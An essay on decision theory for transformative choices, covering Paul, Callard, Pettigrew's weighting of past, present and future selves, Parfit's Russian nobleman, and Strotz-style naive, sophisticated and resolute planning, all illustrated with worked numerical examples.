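Paul proposes that people stop trying to predict how much they will enjoy a transformed life and instead ask whether they want to discover who they would become. She calls this choosing for revelation. A person can know before choosing how curious she is, so she can still rank her options. Paul thinks such discoveries can have value even when they involve suffering.

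This proposal gives a reason to change only to people who value discovering who they might become. Paul allows for this, because on her view a person may also choose to avoid the revelation. But people who don't value the discovery may still want to know whether parenthood is worth the sacrifice, and the proposal doesn't help them answer that question. Reuter and Messerli report that the vampire case was the only one in which people based their decisions mainly on the value of revelation, though they acknowledge that this doesn't settle what people ought to do.

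Curiosity is also a poor guide when every option is transformative. A woman choosing between becoming a surgeon and becoming a nun will discover a new self either way. And a child might hope its parents had a better reason for having it than to learn about themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests Paul could reply that this objection is moral and applies equally to having a child out of ordinary self-interest. That reply seems fair, but it doesn't make discovery a good enough reason.

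The proposal also does not settle whose values should be used to judge the choice. The wish for discovery is one of the chooser's present values, and parenthood might replace it with a love of routine. Paul therefore still relies on the present self's values, though only on her curiosity.

1000-Word Philosophy's *Transformative Experiences* (2025), an introduction to the debate, suggests that people can choose both rationally and authentically if they are guided by what they believe is objectively meaningful. On this view, a woman who believes that raising a child is deeply meaningful can rationally choose to do it without knowing how it will feel. This is a sensible way to choose when you don't know what an experience will be like, but it helps Aneri less, because police training may change her beliefs about the importance of conformity.

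Ruth Chang holds that a choice can itself change the person who makes it. When a person's other reasons don't settle what to do, she can commit herself to one option and so give herself a further reason for it. This account would fit a gifted student equally drawn to the piano and mathematics, but not Aneri, whose present values already favour conservation.

### Learning to love music

In a 2018 book, Agnes Callard rejects the idea that a person must leap from one set of values to another. She thinks people often acquire a value through long effort, which she calls aspiration. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the aspirant acts on proleptic reasons, which are provisional reasons directed at something good that she only partly grasps. For example, a beginner who wants to appreciate wine doesn't yet know what to notice when she takes a sip.

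Suppose Marta enrols on an evening course about string quartets, which currently bore her, so she can't be going for the pleasure of listening. She might be going to impress a friend, but that would be an ordinary reason, and it would disappear if the friend moved away. If she is aspiring, she goes because she thinks the music has something worth hearing, though she couldn't say what. After a few months she notices a theme return in another key and is pleased. Her reason for going now has more content than in the first week, and if all goes well she will eventually go because she loves quartets.

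Stigler and Becker would say that Marta always valued musical appreciation and is getting better at producing it. On Callard's view, she is learning to value something, which makes it easier to understand why she keeps attending while she is bored and why she regards the boredom as her own shortcoming rather than a fault in Haydn. She also doesn't choose her new values at any single moment, but unlike a drifter, she has some idea of where she is trying to go.

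Not every vague hope of this kind is a good reason. If Marta's friend had been equally enthusiastic about numerology, Marta could have started a numerology course with the same dim sense that it was valuable. She needs some evidence that the value is real, such as her friend's good judgement in other matters or small rewards along the way. Because the reason is provisional, she should be prepared to stop if she still hears nothing after two years. Even if she came to love the subject, that wouldn't prove its value, since people can grow fond of almost anything they spend enough time on.

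Callard treats parenthood in a similar way. Prospective parents often think and read about it for years, so the decision is only one part of a longer change. This preparation makes the change less abrupt than becoming a vampire. But after some point they can't go back to being childless, whereas Marta can leave her course at any time.

Proleptic reasons work best for people who already want to change. Marta wishes she loved music, so she already cares about becoming someone who does. Aneri has no wish to value conformity more, and the change would be a side effect of taking a job. Callard's account explains how it can be rational to pursue a value that one only partly understands, but it gives Aneri no reason to accept a value that she understands fairly well and doesn't want.

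### What people consider when they decide

Reuter and Messerli accept that people can't know what a transformative experience will be like, but deny that this usually matters enough to prevent a rational choice. Their example is Mary, who is deciding whether to have a child. She gives her partner's wishes 40 per cent of the weight in her decision, money 35 per cent, and what parenthood would be like 25 per cent. For each consideration, she divides one point between having a child and not having one. Her partner very much wants a child, so she gives that whole point to having one. Money favours neither option, so she splits that point evenly. She has no idea how to divide the point for what parenthood would be like.

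Counting only what Mary knows, having a child scores 0.4 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.575, and not having one scores 0.4 × 0 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.175. Even if the unknown 0.25 goes entirely to not having a child, that option reaches only 0.425, so Mary can rank her options without knowing what parenthood is like.

She is a little lucky that the known considerations settle her choice. If her partner were only mildly keen, so that this consideration split 0.6 to 0.4, the known scores would be 0.415 and 0.335, and the unknown part could reverse their order. If what parenthood is like made up more than half of the decision, the other considerations could never settle it, even if they all strongly favored the same option. The less weight people give to the experience itself, the more likely they are to be able to choose rationally.

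Reuter and Messerli take Paul's premise about the central role of subjective value to be a claim about how people actually decide, which a survey can provide direct evidence about. They ran a series of studies measuring how much weight people give to different considerations in transformative decisions. They found that what an outcome would be like was only one consideration among many, and often a minor one. They conclude that people have a good chance of choosing rationally.

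However, people may give the experience little weight because they can't assess it. Psychologists have found that people tend to rely on whatever is easiest to evaluate. A house-hunter who can't tell how noisy a street is at night may choose by the number of bedrooms, though noise will matter more to her once she has moved in. If prospective parents do something similar, the low weights result from Paul's problem. Researchers could test this by telling some survey participants how much they would enjoy parenthood and seeing whether they then gave enjoyment more weight.

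*Shahar Hechtlinger*, a Max Planck Institute for Human Development interview with a psychologist who studies these decisions, describes how people make them in practice. Some choose as the person they are now, and others as an ideal or future self. The judo champion Saeid Mollaei, under pressure from Iran to withdraw from contests against Israelis, decided to pursue his lifelong dream of Olympic victory. Other people try out a change before committing to it, much as Ullmann-Margalit recommended. In Hechtlinger's own study, people often used simple strategies for themselves but recommended more complex ones to others, so it is hard to tell which they think best.

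Even if the survey results are right, Mary's calculation uses the weights she has before she becomes a parent. Suppose parenthood turns out badly, so that the third point splits 0.1 to 0.9 against it. She was still right to have the child according to her original weights, by 0.6 to 0.4. But suppose parenthood has also changed her priorities, and she now gives 60 per cent of the weight to what her life is like and 20 per cent each to money and her partner's wishes. She should have remained childless according to these new weights, by 0.64 to 0.36.

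## Can the goals of present and future selves be weighed together?

Mary's decision to have a child was right according to her old priorities but wrong according to her new ones. A rule for such choices could count only the agent's present goals, only her future goals, or both. If it counts both, it has to give each a weight.

### Counting only present goals

The simplest rule is to maximise expected utility using the beliefs and utilities one has when choosing. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit discussed this kind of view as the present-aim theory, on which a person has most reason to do whatever would best achieve his present aims. On this theory, Aneri should take the conservation job because she now rates it at 6 and police work at 3, even though police training would raise her rating of police work to 7.

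Parfit contrasted the theory with the view that a rational person always pursues her own interests over her whole life. That view allows Aneri to favour herself over strangers, but not her present aims over her future ones. Parfit thought this was an awkward halfway position, because someone who asks why she should care about other people's aims can equally ask why she should care now about aims she will have only later.

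The present-aim theory doesn't require people to be short-sighted. Strohmaier and Messerli describe Luke, who realises he will prefer fishing to working when he is older. If he cares about his older self's happiness, his present goals already give him a reason to save more each month, and counting the future wish separately would count it twice. Strohmaier and Messerli also report that the philosopher Isaacs (2020) sees no special problem in changing preferences, because decision theory doesn't depend on future utilities. This fits the common reading of decision theory as an account of means to ends, since it would be odd to take the means to an end one doesn't yet have.

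Another defence is that an agent cannot predict her future goals, so she must rely on her present ones. This seems too pessimistic. Strohmaier and Messerli cite research in which about a fifth of parents regretted parenthood. A prospective parent with no reason to think herself unusual can therefore put her chance of regret at roughly 20 per cent.

The theory that only present goals count looks worse if Luke despises the idea of a life spent fishing. He might then save less on purpose, so that his older self has to go on working. According to the theory, he is making no mistake, because keeping his older self at work is one of his present goals. Pettigrew calls this a tyranny of the current self, and thinks it is parochial never to let future values count.

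Parfit preferred a critical version of the theory, on which some aims are irrational however firmly a person holds them. A defender of that version could say that Luke's hostility to his older self is irrational. She would still face the problem of weights, because she would have to explain how much concern for one's future self is rational.

### Regretting either choice

In *Prudence for changing selves*, Bykvist (2006) considers a person who will prefer being unmarried if she marries and being married if she doesn't. The following utilities are one way to fill in the case.

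| Her choice | How she will rate married life | How she will rate single life |
|---|---|---|
| Marry | 5 | 7 |
| Stay single | 4 | 2 |

She will regret whatever she does. Bykvist argues that her choice should depend on how she would feel about each life while leading it, not on how she would have felt about it if she had never led it. On this view, only the 5 and the 2 matter, so she should marry.

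This approach still counts the pain of regret. If a married woman's longing for single life makes her marriage worse, her rating of 5 for the marriage already reflects that. Bykvist leaves out the 7 she gives single life, because nobody will ever lead that life while holding a married woman's opinion of it.

Pettigrew has a simpler example in which a diner chooses between two menus. The first starts with a pill that will make him love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, and he then gets the sorbet. The second starts with a pill that will make him hate both, but the sorbet slightly more, and he then gets the ice cream. Whichever menu he picks, he will prefer the ice cream to the sorbet, yet the menu with the sorbet is obviously better.

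Bykvist's principle is convincing about which attitudes to leave out, but it is harder to apply to Aneri. Over her years at work, the police career scores higher, by 7 to 6. But she is also leading her life now, and at this stage she doesn't want to be a police officer.

### Treating a person as a group

Pettigrew's solution is to think of a person as something like the University of Bristol, which has lasted a long time although its members keep changing. A person's members are her selves at different times. The current self is a kind of chief executive, who decides for the whole and then hands over to a successor. In a later article for a general audience, Pettigrew says the current self has something like a moral duty to the other selves, though it may give its own values a bit more weight.

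On this view, the value of an act *a* is

V(a) = Σ P(s given a) × [w₁U₁(a and s) + w₂U₂(a and s) + … + wₙUₙ(a and s)]

P is the person's present degree of belief, as in the ordinary formula. U₁ to Uₙ are the utilities that her past, present and future selves assign to the outcome, and the weights w₁ to wₙ add up to 1. Each state *s* specifies both what will happen in the world and how her values will develop. Only the selves who exist in a life help determine its value, so Pettigrew, like Bykvist, leaves out attitudes to lives the person never leads.

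He averages the utilities of Aneri's selves but not their beliefs. All of her selves want their beliefs to be accurate, and her present self can take account of whatever she knows about what the others believe. The selves share no such aim for their values, so a later Aneri would have grounds to complain if the present one used only her own values.

Suppose Aneri gives her present self a weight of α and her later self the remaining 1 − α. Then

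V(police) = 3α + 7(1 − α) = 7 − 4α

V(conservation) = 6α + 6(1 − α) = 6

She should join the police only if α is below 1/4. With equal weights, police work scores 5 and she should turn it down. The threshold depends heavily on how much the later Aneri would value the job. In one of Pettigrew's own versions, she now rates police work at 3 and conservation at 5 but would come to rate police work at 10. She should then join if α is below 5/7.

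The rule also explains what is wrong with choosing something because "I'll be glad I did it". In Pettigrew's example, Deborah wants a baby but has a virus. If she becomes pregnant now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around 40, a risk she can avoid by waiting three months. She would love either child so much that she would be glad to have had that one and not the other. Her two possible future selves are equally pleased with their choices, so their utilities cancel out. Her present preference for a child without the risk breaks the tie, so she should wait.

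### A common scale

Aneri's threshold of 1/4 assumes that the utilities of her present and later selves are on the same scale. If we doubled all the later Aneri's utilities, they would represent her preferences just as well. But police work would then score 3α + 14(1 − α), and she should join if α were below 8/11.

An ordinary group can sometimes make a choice using a common unit of utility but no common zero. If five friends are choosing a restaurant, adding 10 to all of one friend's utilities raises the total for every restaurant by the same amount, so her zero point doesn't affect the choice. But the Aneri who loves police work exists only if the present Aneri joins the police. Adding 10 to her utilities would raise the total for police work but not for conservation. Pettigrew therefore needs a common zero as well as a common unit.

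One proposal sets each self's worst outcome at 0 and best outcome at 1. Pettigrew objects that a man who kept imagining more horrible tortures would then have to value lemon ice cream more each time, because a worse outcome at 0 would move the ice cream up the scale. Another proposal is to find two things a person values as much as she ever did, such as chocolate and vanilla ice cream, and use them as fixed points. This fails because utilities belong to whole outcomes. Once Aneri loves police work, she values an officer's life with chocolate ice cream in it more than she used to, even if the ice cream adds no more than before.

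Pettigrew's own method is to compare gaps. An officer who once rated her favourite career at 7 and police work at 3 might say that police work has since risen in her estimation by the old gap between the two, which takes it from 3 to 7. She might add that conservation has fallen by the old gap between two other careers, which she rated at 5 and 3, which takes it from 6 to 4. Together, the two judgements fix both the unit and the zero of her later scale.

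People do make comparisons like this, and they can do so without sensing the absolute strength of a desire. But Aneri needs the answer before she trains, and only someone who has been through the change can compare the two sets of values from experience. She could ask serving officers, but they would have to remember how much they used to want other things. Strohmaier and Messerli point out that mothers often remember that childbirth hurt but not what the pain felt like, and that people's memories of how they valued an experience are also flawed. They question whether people with such memories can compare utilities between their selves, and refer to Ahmed's (2021) review, *Choosing for Changing Selves, Richard Pettigrew*, which also discusses these comparisons.

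Strohmaier and Messerli suggest that Pettigrew could reply that every kind of decision theory relies on memory, since nobody could sensibly choose between a rollercoaster and a museum if no one remembered what either was like. This is true, but a rough memory is usually enough for choosing a day out, whereas a small error could change Aneri's decision. If the later Aneri rates police work at 6 instead of 7, it scores 6 − 3α, and she should turn it down if she gives her present self any weight.

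### How finely should outcomes be described?

Pettigrew raises another difficulty for his rule with the example of a person deciding whether to adopt a girl called Sophie. The person rates adopting at 2 and not adopting at 1. Sophie is equally likely to be an introvert or an extrovert, and at present the person doesn't mind which.

Five years after adopting, the parent will be 75 per cent confident that Sophie has one of the two personalities. The parent will rate having a child of that kind at 6 and a child of the other kind at −10, so the expected utility of having adopted will be 0.75 × 6 − 0.25 × 10 = 2. After ten years, there is a 2/3 chance that the parent will be certain of the same personality, and will rate it at 2 and the other at 0. Otherwise, the parent will be 75 per cent confident of the opposite personality, and will again rate the kind they think likelier at 6 and the other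 at −10. The expected utility of having adopted is 2 in every case.

Suppose the parent's selves at the three times have equal weight, and the only outcomes are adopting and not adopting. Adopting scores 2 at each time and not adopting scores 1, so adopting has the higher average and the parent should adopt.

But the outcomes could also specify Sophie's personality. Pettigrew's rule then requires the person to average the three selves' utilities for each possibility and weight those averages by present beliefs. The eight possibilities fall into three groups.

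| What happens after adoption | Average utility | Probability in Pettigrew's example |
|---|---|---|
| The parent becomes certain and is right | (2 + 6 + 2)/3 = 10/3 | 1/3 |
| The parent becomes certain and is wrong | (2 − 10 + 0)/3 = −8/3 | 1/3 |
| The parent switches to the opposite opinion | (2 + 6 − 10)/3 = −2/3 | 1/3 |

Adopting now scores 1/3 × (10/3 − 8/3 − 2/3) = 0, and the person should not adopt. The advice has changed although the person has learned nothing new. The philosopher Matthias Hild, who discovered this kind of problem in group decisions, constructed a case in which the preferred option switches endlessly back and forth as the description becomes more detailed.

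Pettigrew replies that priority goes to a description fine enough to include everything that any of the person's past, present or possible future selves cares about. Further detail makes no difference to anyone's utilities. Someone who cared only about her own pleasure and pain, for example, would not need to specify Mozart's height. Sophie's personality matters to the later selves, so the finer description applies, and adopting scores 0.

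The probabilities in the example are odd, however, because they include a 1/3 chance that the parent becomes certain about Sophie's personality and is wrong, although Pettigrew describes the parent as gaining evidence about her. If the evidence were good, a parent who became certain would be right, and the probabilities in the table would be 2/3, 0 and 1/3. Adopting would then score 2/3 × 10/3 − 1/3 × 2/3 = 2, the same as under the coarse description. With these utilities and equal weights, the conflict arises only if the parent's later opinions about Sophie are unreliable.

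Suppose, then, that parents simply talk themselves into such opinions. This version of the example supports Pettigrew's reply. Under the coarse description, the later selves rate adopting at 2 because they are confident that they have the kind of child they want. The person deciding now knows that this confidence will be baseless. The finer description lets her use the later selves' values without their mistaken beliefs, which is how Pettigrew wants people to treat other selves. (Good evidence doesn't prevent every conflict between descriptions. They can still disagree if the weights depend on how the parent's values turn out.)

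Under the finer description, the person may have to reject an option that all her selves prefer. Judging by their own beliefs, the present self and every possible later self would rather adopt Sophie. Pettigrew accepts this because people can agree for incompatible reasons. In another of his examples, Isaak and Jeremy both prefer an Italian restaurant to a Thai one. Isaak would love the Thai restaurant's chicken curry but is 90 per cent sure that it isn't on the menu tonight. Jeremy is 90 per cent sure that it is, but slightly prefers what the Italian restaurant would then be serving. Their agreement depends on each holding a belief that the other rejects. If they average their beliefs and their utilities with equal weight, the Thai restaurant wins by 4 to 2.5.

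Pettigrew's reply works better as an account of the right choice than as advice. To follow it, Aneri would have to list everything any later self might care about, including things that have never occurred to her. If she left out, say, the loyalty of fellow officers, a fuller description might reverse her ranking, and she would have no way of knowing. This is a serious limitation for Pettigrew, who wants a theory that people can use when they deliberate.

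### Setting the weights

Giving past, present and future selves equal weight can make it too attractive to abandon one's values. Suppose a woman rates life in her oppressive society at 2 and could raise it to 4 by campaigning for reform. She could instead teach herself to admire the oppression, and would then rate life there at 9. With equal weights, campaigning scores 4 and learning to admire the oppression scores (2 + 2 + 9)/3, or about 4.3.

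Pettigrew thinks it would be monstrous for her to make that choice. He allows that she might give no weight to a self with such values, but he wants a more general solution, because people can also sell out in less terrible ways. He proposes that a self should usually get less weight the further its values are from the present self's. Only values that bear on the decision count, so disagreement about unrelated things doesn't reduce a self's weight.

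This proposal draws on Parfit's idea that what matters between a person's earlier and later selves is how strongly they are connected. Parfit imagined a young Russian nobleman who arranges to give his estates to the peasants and has his wife promise not to let him change his mind. Years later, he asks her to release the land to him. Parfit thought she should refuse, because in an important sense she made the promise to a different man.

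Weighting by similarity can also stop a later self with extreme goals from dominating the decision. With fixed weights, if the retired Fernando wanted strongly enough to give his pension money to his children, his wish would always outweigh the present Fernando's wish to give some of it to charity. The two wishes can stay in balance if the retired Fernando's weight falls fast enough as his wish grows stronger. A wish ten times as strong will still gain influence unless its weight drops to about a tenth of what it was.

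A person may also have reason to give more weight to the goals of her nearer future selves, since she usually shares more memories and beliefs with her self next year than with her self in 30 years. Weights that fall with time can lead her to accept a series of trades that together make her worse off, though Pettigrew doesn't think this makes the weights irrational.

Even if each later self has a small weight, their combined weight can be large because a career contains many of them. Suppose Aneri would be an officer for 40 years and treats each year as a separate self. Her present year would have to count more than 13 times as much as each later year to have over 1/4 of the total weight. If she used months instead, the present month would have to count about 160 times as much as each later month. The rule therefore needs either a principle for dividing a life into selves or weights that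 account for how long each self lasts.

Pettigrew also thinks that past selves have a claim when the present self benefits from their sacrifices. Strohmaier and Messerli apply this to Anne, who worked hard and saved so that she could one day have a child, but now prefers to travel. Because she enjoys the results of her earlier efforts, she owes her younger self's wish some weight. If she remembers that wish only vaguely, they doubt that she could average over several possible pasts, as she would over possible futures, because only the sacrifices she actually made can create an obligation. Aneri's past selves strengthen the case for conservation, since they share her present values.

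These considerations leave the weights largely open, and Pettigrew agrees that rationality alone places few limits on them. *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* (Burri, 2022) argues that the theory is therefore of limited practical use. Fernando can support the donation by giving his present self enough weight, or oppose it by giving his retired self enough. Once he has decided, he can check that some set of weights would justify his choice, but this doesn't help him decide.

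Burri also doubts that similarity to one's present values is always a good guide. She imagines Fernanda, who would like to spend a tenth of her retirement savings on quirky portraits but will prefer to give the money to charity when she retires. If her present self has the most weight, she should commit herself to the portraits. Burri thinks it would be at least as reasonable to give her retired self more weight because its values are morally better. Pettigrew's rule allows this, but only because it lets people set the weights for other reasons too.

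Strohmaier and Messerli are wary of bringing morality into the weighing at all. They ask whether someone who rejects objective moral truths would be unable to choose rationally when her preferences might change. She could still set weights by similarity or closeness in time, but she would have no moral grounds for preferring one self's values to another's, and her choice might depend on such grounds.

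Aneri can decide without settling most of this. If there is an 80 per cent chance that training would change her values, police work scores 0.8 × (7 − 4α) + 0.2 × 3 = 6.2 − 3.2α, so she should join only if α is below 1/16. Even if she divides her career into 40 yearly selves, conservation scores higher once her present year counts about three times as much as each later year. If the chance that her values would change is below the 75 per cent threshold found earlier, conservation scores higher whatever weights she uses.

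## How can someone follow a plan that their later self will not want to finish?

Aneri had to decide whose goals should count. Even someone who has settled that question may be unable to carry out her decision, because her later self has to do part of the work. Lena, for example, works at a small charity and has been offered a well-paid job at a bank. She would like to take the job and give the salary away. By her present goals, taking the job and giving the salary away is worth 10, staying at the charity is worth 6, and taking the job and keeping the salary is worth 2. But she expects that a few years among rich colleagues would make her prefer to keep the money.

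Suppose Lena considers only her present goals. She still can't simply choose her favourite plan, because today she can only decide whether to take the job.

### Plans that people revise

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a consumer who must spread a fixed stock of goods over a period of years. The consumer knows what he will want and what he will have, so nothing can surprise him. At time τ, the value he gives a plan is

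Φ(τ) = ∫ λ(t − τ) × u(C(t), t) dt

C(t) is his consumption at time t, and u is the utility of consuming that amount then. The weight λ depends on how far away t is. Strotz contrasted this with caring about a particular date. A man may look forward to champagne on 26 September because that is his birthday, and the date will matter to him as much in August as it did in January. But if he gives the champagne little weight because it is months away, that weight will rise as the day approaches.

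The consumer picks the best plan today but is free to reconsider it tomorrow. Strotz proved that the consumer is certain to keep to the plan only if λ falls at a constant rate, so that each year counts for, say, 90 per cent as much as the year before. Standard models of saving over a lifetime assume a constant rate, so later selves in those models have no incentive to depart from the original plan (Groneck 2024).

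Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but a month later would take $100 at once over $110 the next day, as Lattimore and Hutter (2011) note in *Time Consistent Discounting*. This reversal occurs if a person multiplies the value of money d days away by 1/(1 + 0.2d). At first, the $100 is worth 100/7 = 14.3 to them and the $110 is worth 110/7.2 = 15.3, so they plan to wait for the $110. Thirty days later, the $100 is worth 100 and the $110 is worth 110/1.2 = 91.7, so they take the $100. If the multiplier instead fell by a constant 5 per cent with each day of delay, the $110 would always be worth 1.045 times as much to them as the $100, and they would wait as planned.

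An agent that constantly replans can end up with nothing. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that cares only about the present step and the next one. At each step it can collect a reward or wait, and the reward grows from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on. The agent waits at the first step, planning to collect 2/3 at the second, but then waits again for 3/4. It keeps postponing in this way and never collects anything. An agent that discounted rewards by 20 per cent for each step of delay would value the first three at 0.5, 0.8 × 2/3 = 0.53 and 0.64 × 3/4 = 0.48. It would plan to collect its reward at the second step, and would do so.

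Strotz's consumer has the same attitude to delay every day. Only his position in time changes, so he doesn't really acquire new goals. Edward McClennen points out in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) that the technical parts of Strotz's paper are mostly about people who overvalue consumption in the near future. Shefrin (2025) observes that when economists speak of changing utility functions, they usually mean that people seem to change their minds, as when someone keeps putting a task off until tomorrow. Lena's goals themselves would change, because she would care less about the people her salary could help, however soon the money reached them.

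### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

According to Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, the economist Peter Hammond widened the analysis in 1976 by focusing on preference reversals, whether tastes change on their own or because of what a person does. His example is a person thinking of trying an addictive drug. The person would most like to take it for a while and stop before it does any harm, and would least like to become an addict. But once he has started, he will prefer to go on.

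A naive chooser ignores the coming change in his goals and at each point follows whichever plan looks best, so he starts the drug intending to stop, but doesn't stop. A sophisticated chooser predicts what he will later do, discards any plan he won't follow, and picks the best of the rest, so he never starts the drug. Strotz called this consistent planning. McClennen added resolute choice, in which the chooser adopts the plan that looks best at the outset and carries it out even when he later prefers to do something else. A resolute chooser takes the drug and stops in time.

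Lena's choice has the same structure, with the job in place of the drug.

| Lena's approach | What she does | Value by her present goals |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Takes the job meaning to give, then keeps the salary | 2 |
| Sophisticated | Stays at the charity | 6 |
| Resolute | Takes the job and gives the salary away | 10 |

If a sophisticated Lena isn't certain that she will change, she can calculate expected utility in the usual way. Let *p* be the probability that she would keep her present goal at the bank. The job then scores 10*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 8*p*, which is more than 6 only if *p* is above 1/2. A naive chooser in effect sets *p* at 1. Many people may come close to this without realising it, since participants in the studies of the end of history illusion expected to change less than older people remembered changing.

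### Can a resolution last?

Resolute choice gives Lena the best result by her present goals, and McClennen's defence of it relies largely on such results. A person who can stick to her plans gets 10, while one who can only predict her own behaviour gets 6. Strotz, by contrast, thought it irrational to obey a plan that is no longer the best just because it was the best when viewed from an earlier date.

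McClennen's defence is most convincing for temptation. Someone who plans to go to bed at eleven may want to watch another episode when eleven comes, but she favoured going to bed beforehand and will be glad the next morning if she did. Lena's later self, however, would never be glad that she had given the money away. If she asked why she should go on giving, she could be told that resolute people get better results, but those results would be better only by goals she no longer had.

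The later Lena might still follow her resolution if she still cared about keeping her word to herself. Suppose she rates keeping the salary at 8 and giving it away at 5, but subtracts 4 for breaking her resolution. Keeping the salary then scores 4, so she will give it away. But then she prefers giving overall, and a sophisticated chooser who foresaw this would also take the job. Resolute choice is a separate strategy only if a person can act against her overall preference at the time.

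Strotz thought that upbringing teaches many people to behave consistently without changing their underlying tastes, and that splurges and binges are lapses in this training. If he was right, people can resist a passing preference, but it is much harder to believe that Lena could resist a settled one for 30 years.

### Paying to be bound

Lena could instead make it impossible for her later self to keep the money. Strotz began his paper with a passage from the *Odyssey* in which Odysseus asks his crew to tie him up, and to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. He found more ordinary examples in insurance policies and savings clubs that paid poor returns. He also took his own salary over twelve months instead of nine, although being paid sooner would have earned him useful interest. Schelling (1980), in *The Intimate Contest for Self-Command*, describes the Christmas savings schemes that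 banks offered to people who found it hard to save. Strotz expected people to regret such commitments, at least for a time, because otherwise they would have had no reason to make them.

If Lena signs a contract that has the bank send her salary straight to a charity, she gets 10 minus the cost of the contract. Her best alternative is worth 6, so the contract is worth signing at any cost below 4. She should pay less if her goal might survive anyway. With *p* = 0.7, the job without a contract scores 7.6, so the contract is worth at most 2.4. A naive Lena who was certain to change would gain most from the contract, since it would raise her result from 2 to 10, but she would pay nothing for it because she wouldn't see the need.

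Strotz was puzzled that people don't bind themselves more often. He explained this by their uncertainty about their future tastes and opportunities, which makes them willing to give something up to keep their options open. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that Lena will fall seriously ill and need her salary, and that being ill without it is worth −12 by her present goals. The contract is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 12 = 5.6, so she should stay at the charity if staying is still worth 6 overall. An exemption for illness would help, but someone else would have to judge whether she was really ill or had only changed her mind.

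### The nobleman's authority over his older self

Parfit's young Russian nobleman gave his wife the power to hold him to his plan. He signed a document that would give his future estates to the peasants, and only she could revoke it. She promised not to, and Parfit thinks she should keep that promise even when her husband asks her to break it.

According to *Parfit and the Russians*, Parfit used the case to show how his account of personal identity affects promising. The person who receives a promise can normally release the one who made it, so the wife seems free to do as her husband asks. Parfit answers that she made the promise to a different man. Pettigrew explains this by pointing out that a son can't release his father from a promise made to his mother.

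It is hard to say when a man has changed enough for this to apply. In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) treats the connection between two selves as a matter of degree, contrary to the common belief that any future person must be either oneself or someone else. But the wife has to decide whether her husband can release her, and she can't tell from degrees of connection where to draw the line.

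Parfit's argument also casts doubt on the young man's own authority to give away the land. If his older self is in effect somebody else, the land was going to belong to that other person. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit compares future selves to future generations, who have no vote on what we do to them and whose interests need protection. He thinks that a boy who starts smoking, hardly caring that it may make him suffer 50 years later, does something morally wrong, because we shouldn't do to our future selves what it would be wrong to do to other people. Since it is usually wrong to give away another person's inheritance, the same principle counts against the young man's gift. He can reply that the peasants have a better claim to the land than he will ever have. That may well be true, but it would support the gift equally well if he never changed his mind.

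Suppose instead that the young man had been a reactionary who made his wife promise never to let him give the estates away, and that he later became a socialist. If a changed man can't release her from a promise made to his younger self, she should stop him from giving the land to the peasants. Most people would probably hope she broke the promise, which suggests that Parfit's example is persuasive partly because the young man's cause is a good one.

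Strotz raised the same question about irrevocable trusts. If the maker of a trust later tries to revoke it, should his earlier or his later wishes decide? Strotz called a person over time "an infinity of individuals" and doubted that the question had a clear answer. He tentatively proposed trusting people's decisions about how to divide their resources among future dates, provided that none of those dates is close. This is sensible when the problem is temptation, because someone dividing money between two distant years has no immediate pleasure to distract him. But distance doesn't make the young nobleman impartial between socialism and private property. It also wouldn't help in Strohmaier and Messerli's example of Luke, who saves less so that his older self can't retire and go fishing.

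Lena's contract would be easier to defend if it allowed her to resign, because her older self would not have to work for nothing. But it would also be less effective, because she could move to another bank and keep what she earned there. Her authority is clearest over money she has already earned, which she can give away each month for as long as she wants.

### Can other people exploit a change of mind?

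People with shifting preferences can also lose money through a series of trades, each of which they want to make at the time. In an example of Pettigrew's, a theatregoer's friend has spare tickets for two musicals, *Hamilton* and *In the Heights*. In the morning the theatregoer prefers *Hamilton*, so when the friend offers him *In the Heights* for free or *Hamilton* for £5, he pays the £5. In the afternoon he prefers *In the Heights*, so he pays another £5 to swap. He has then spent £10 on a ticket he could have had for free.

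A naive Lena ends up with 2 by her old goals, but she is content with the result by her new ones. The theatregoer, by contrast, has done badly by both his morning and his afternoon preferences, since both rank a free ticket to *In the Heights* above the same ticket for £10. Pettigrew reports that the philosopher Arif Ahmed argued that anyone whom others could exploit in this way is irrational. Ahmed's argument would be a problem for any theory that lets preferences reverse, including Pettigrew's own. For example, if Aneri always gives the most weight to her current self, she may want independence at work when her police training begins and stop wanting it later.

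Pettigrew denies that being exploitable makes a person irrational. The theatregoer has no particular reason to expect these two offers, and no fixed preference would serve him better in every situation. If he had preferred *In the Heights* all day, he would have saved £10. But if the friend had let him choose only in the morning, with no chance to swap, he would then have picked the musical he actually liked less that morning.

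Pettigrew contrasts this case with inconsistent beliefs. Suppose a woman is 90 per cent confident that Andi is under five feet tall, but only 40 per cent confident that Andi is under six feet. She will pay £9 for a bet that pays £10 if Andi is under five feet, and she will sell for £4 a bet that pays £10 if Andi is under six feet. She loses £15 if Andi's height is between five and six feet, and £5 otherwise. Pettigrew cites mathematical results showing that, for beliefs like hers, some other set of beliefs would do better on average across the bets she might face, however tall Andi is. These results rely on a fixed scale for measuring what the bets are worth. The theatregoer has no such scale, because his morning and afternoon selves disagree about which ticket is better.

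This seems a good defence of changing preferences, but it doesn't excuse a theatregoer who knew that his preference would change and that he would have a chance to swap. A sophisticated chooser would realise in the morning that he would end up at *In the Heights* either way, and would take the free ticket. In cases like this, people lose money because they fail to plan for the change. People also don't always revise their plans when their tastes change, and *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* finds that this can reduce the danger of exploitation. If Lena came to value money more but still preferred to give her salary away, she would carry out her plan without a contract.

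### When the choice causes the change

Sophisticated choice and binding both depend on knowing how one's goals will change. Strotz's consumer knows exactly how his weights will shift, and Hammond's potential addict is certain that he will become addicted. Someone who doesn't suspect that her goals will change has no reason to take precautions, and someone who expects the wrong change may bind herself in the wrong way.

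In Strotz's model, the consumer's preferences change only because time passes. Hammond's approach covers changes that result from a choice, such as addiction, but takes as given the preferences a person will have at each point. Lena needs to know how her chance of changing depends on how long she stays at the bank and how she lives while there.

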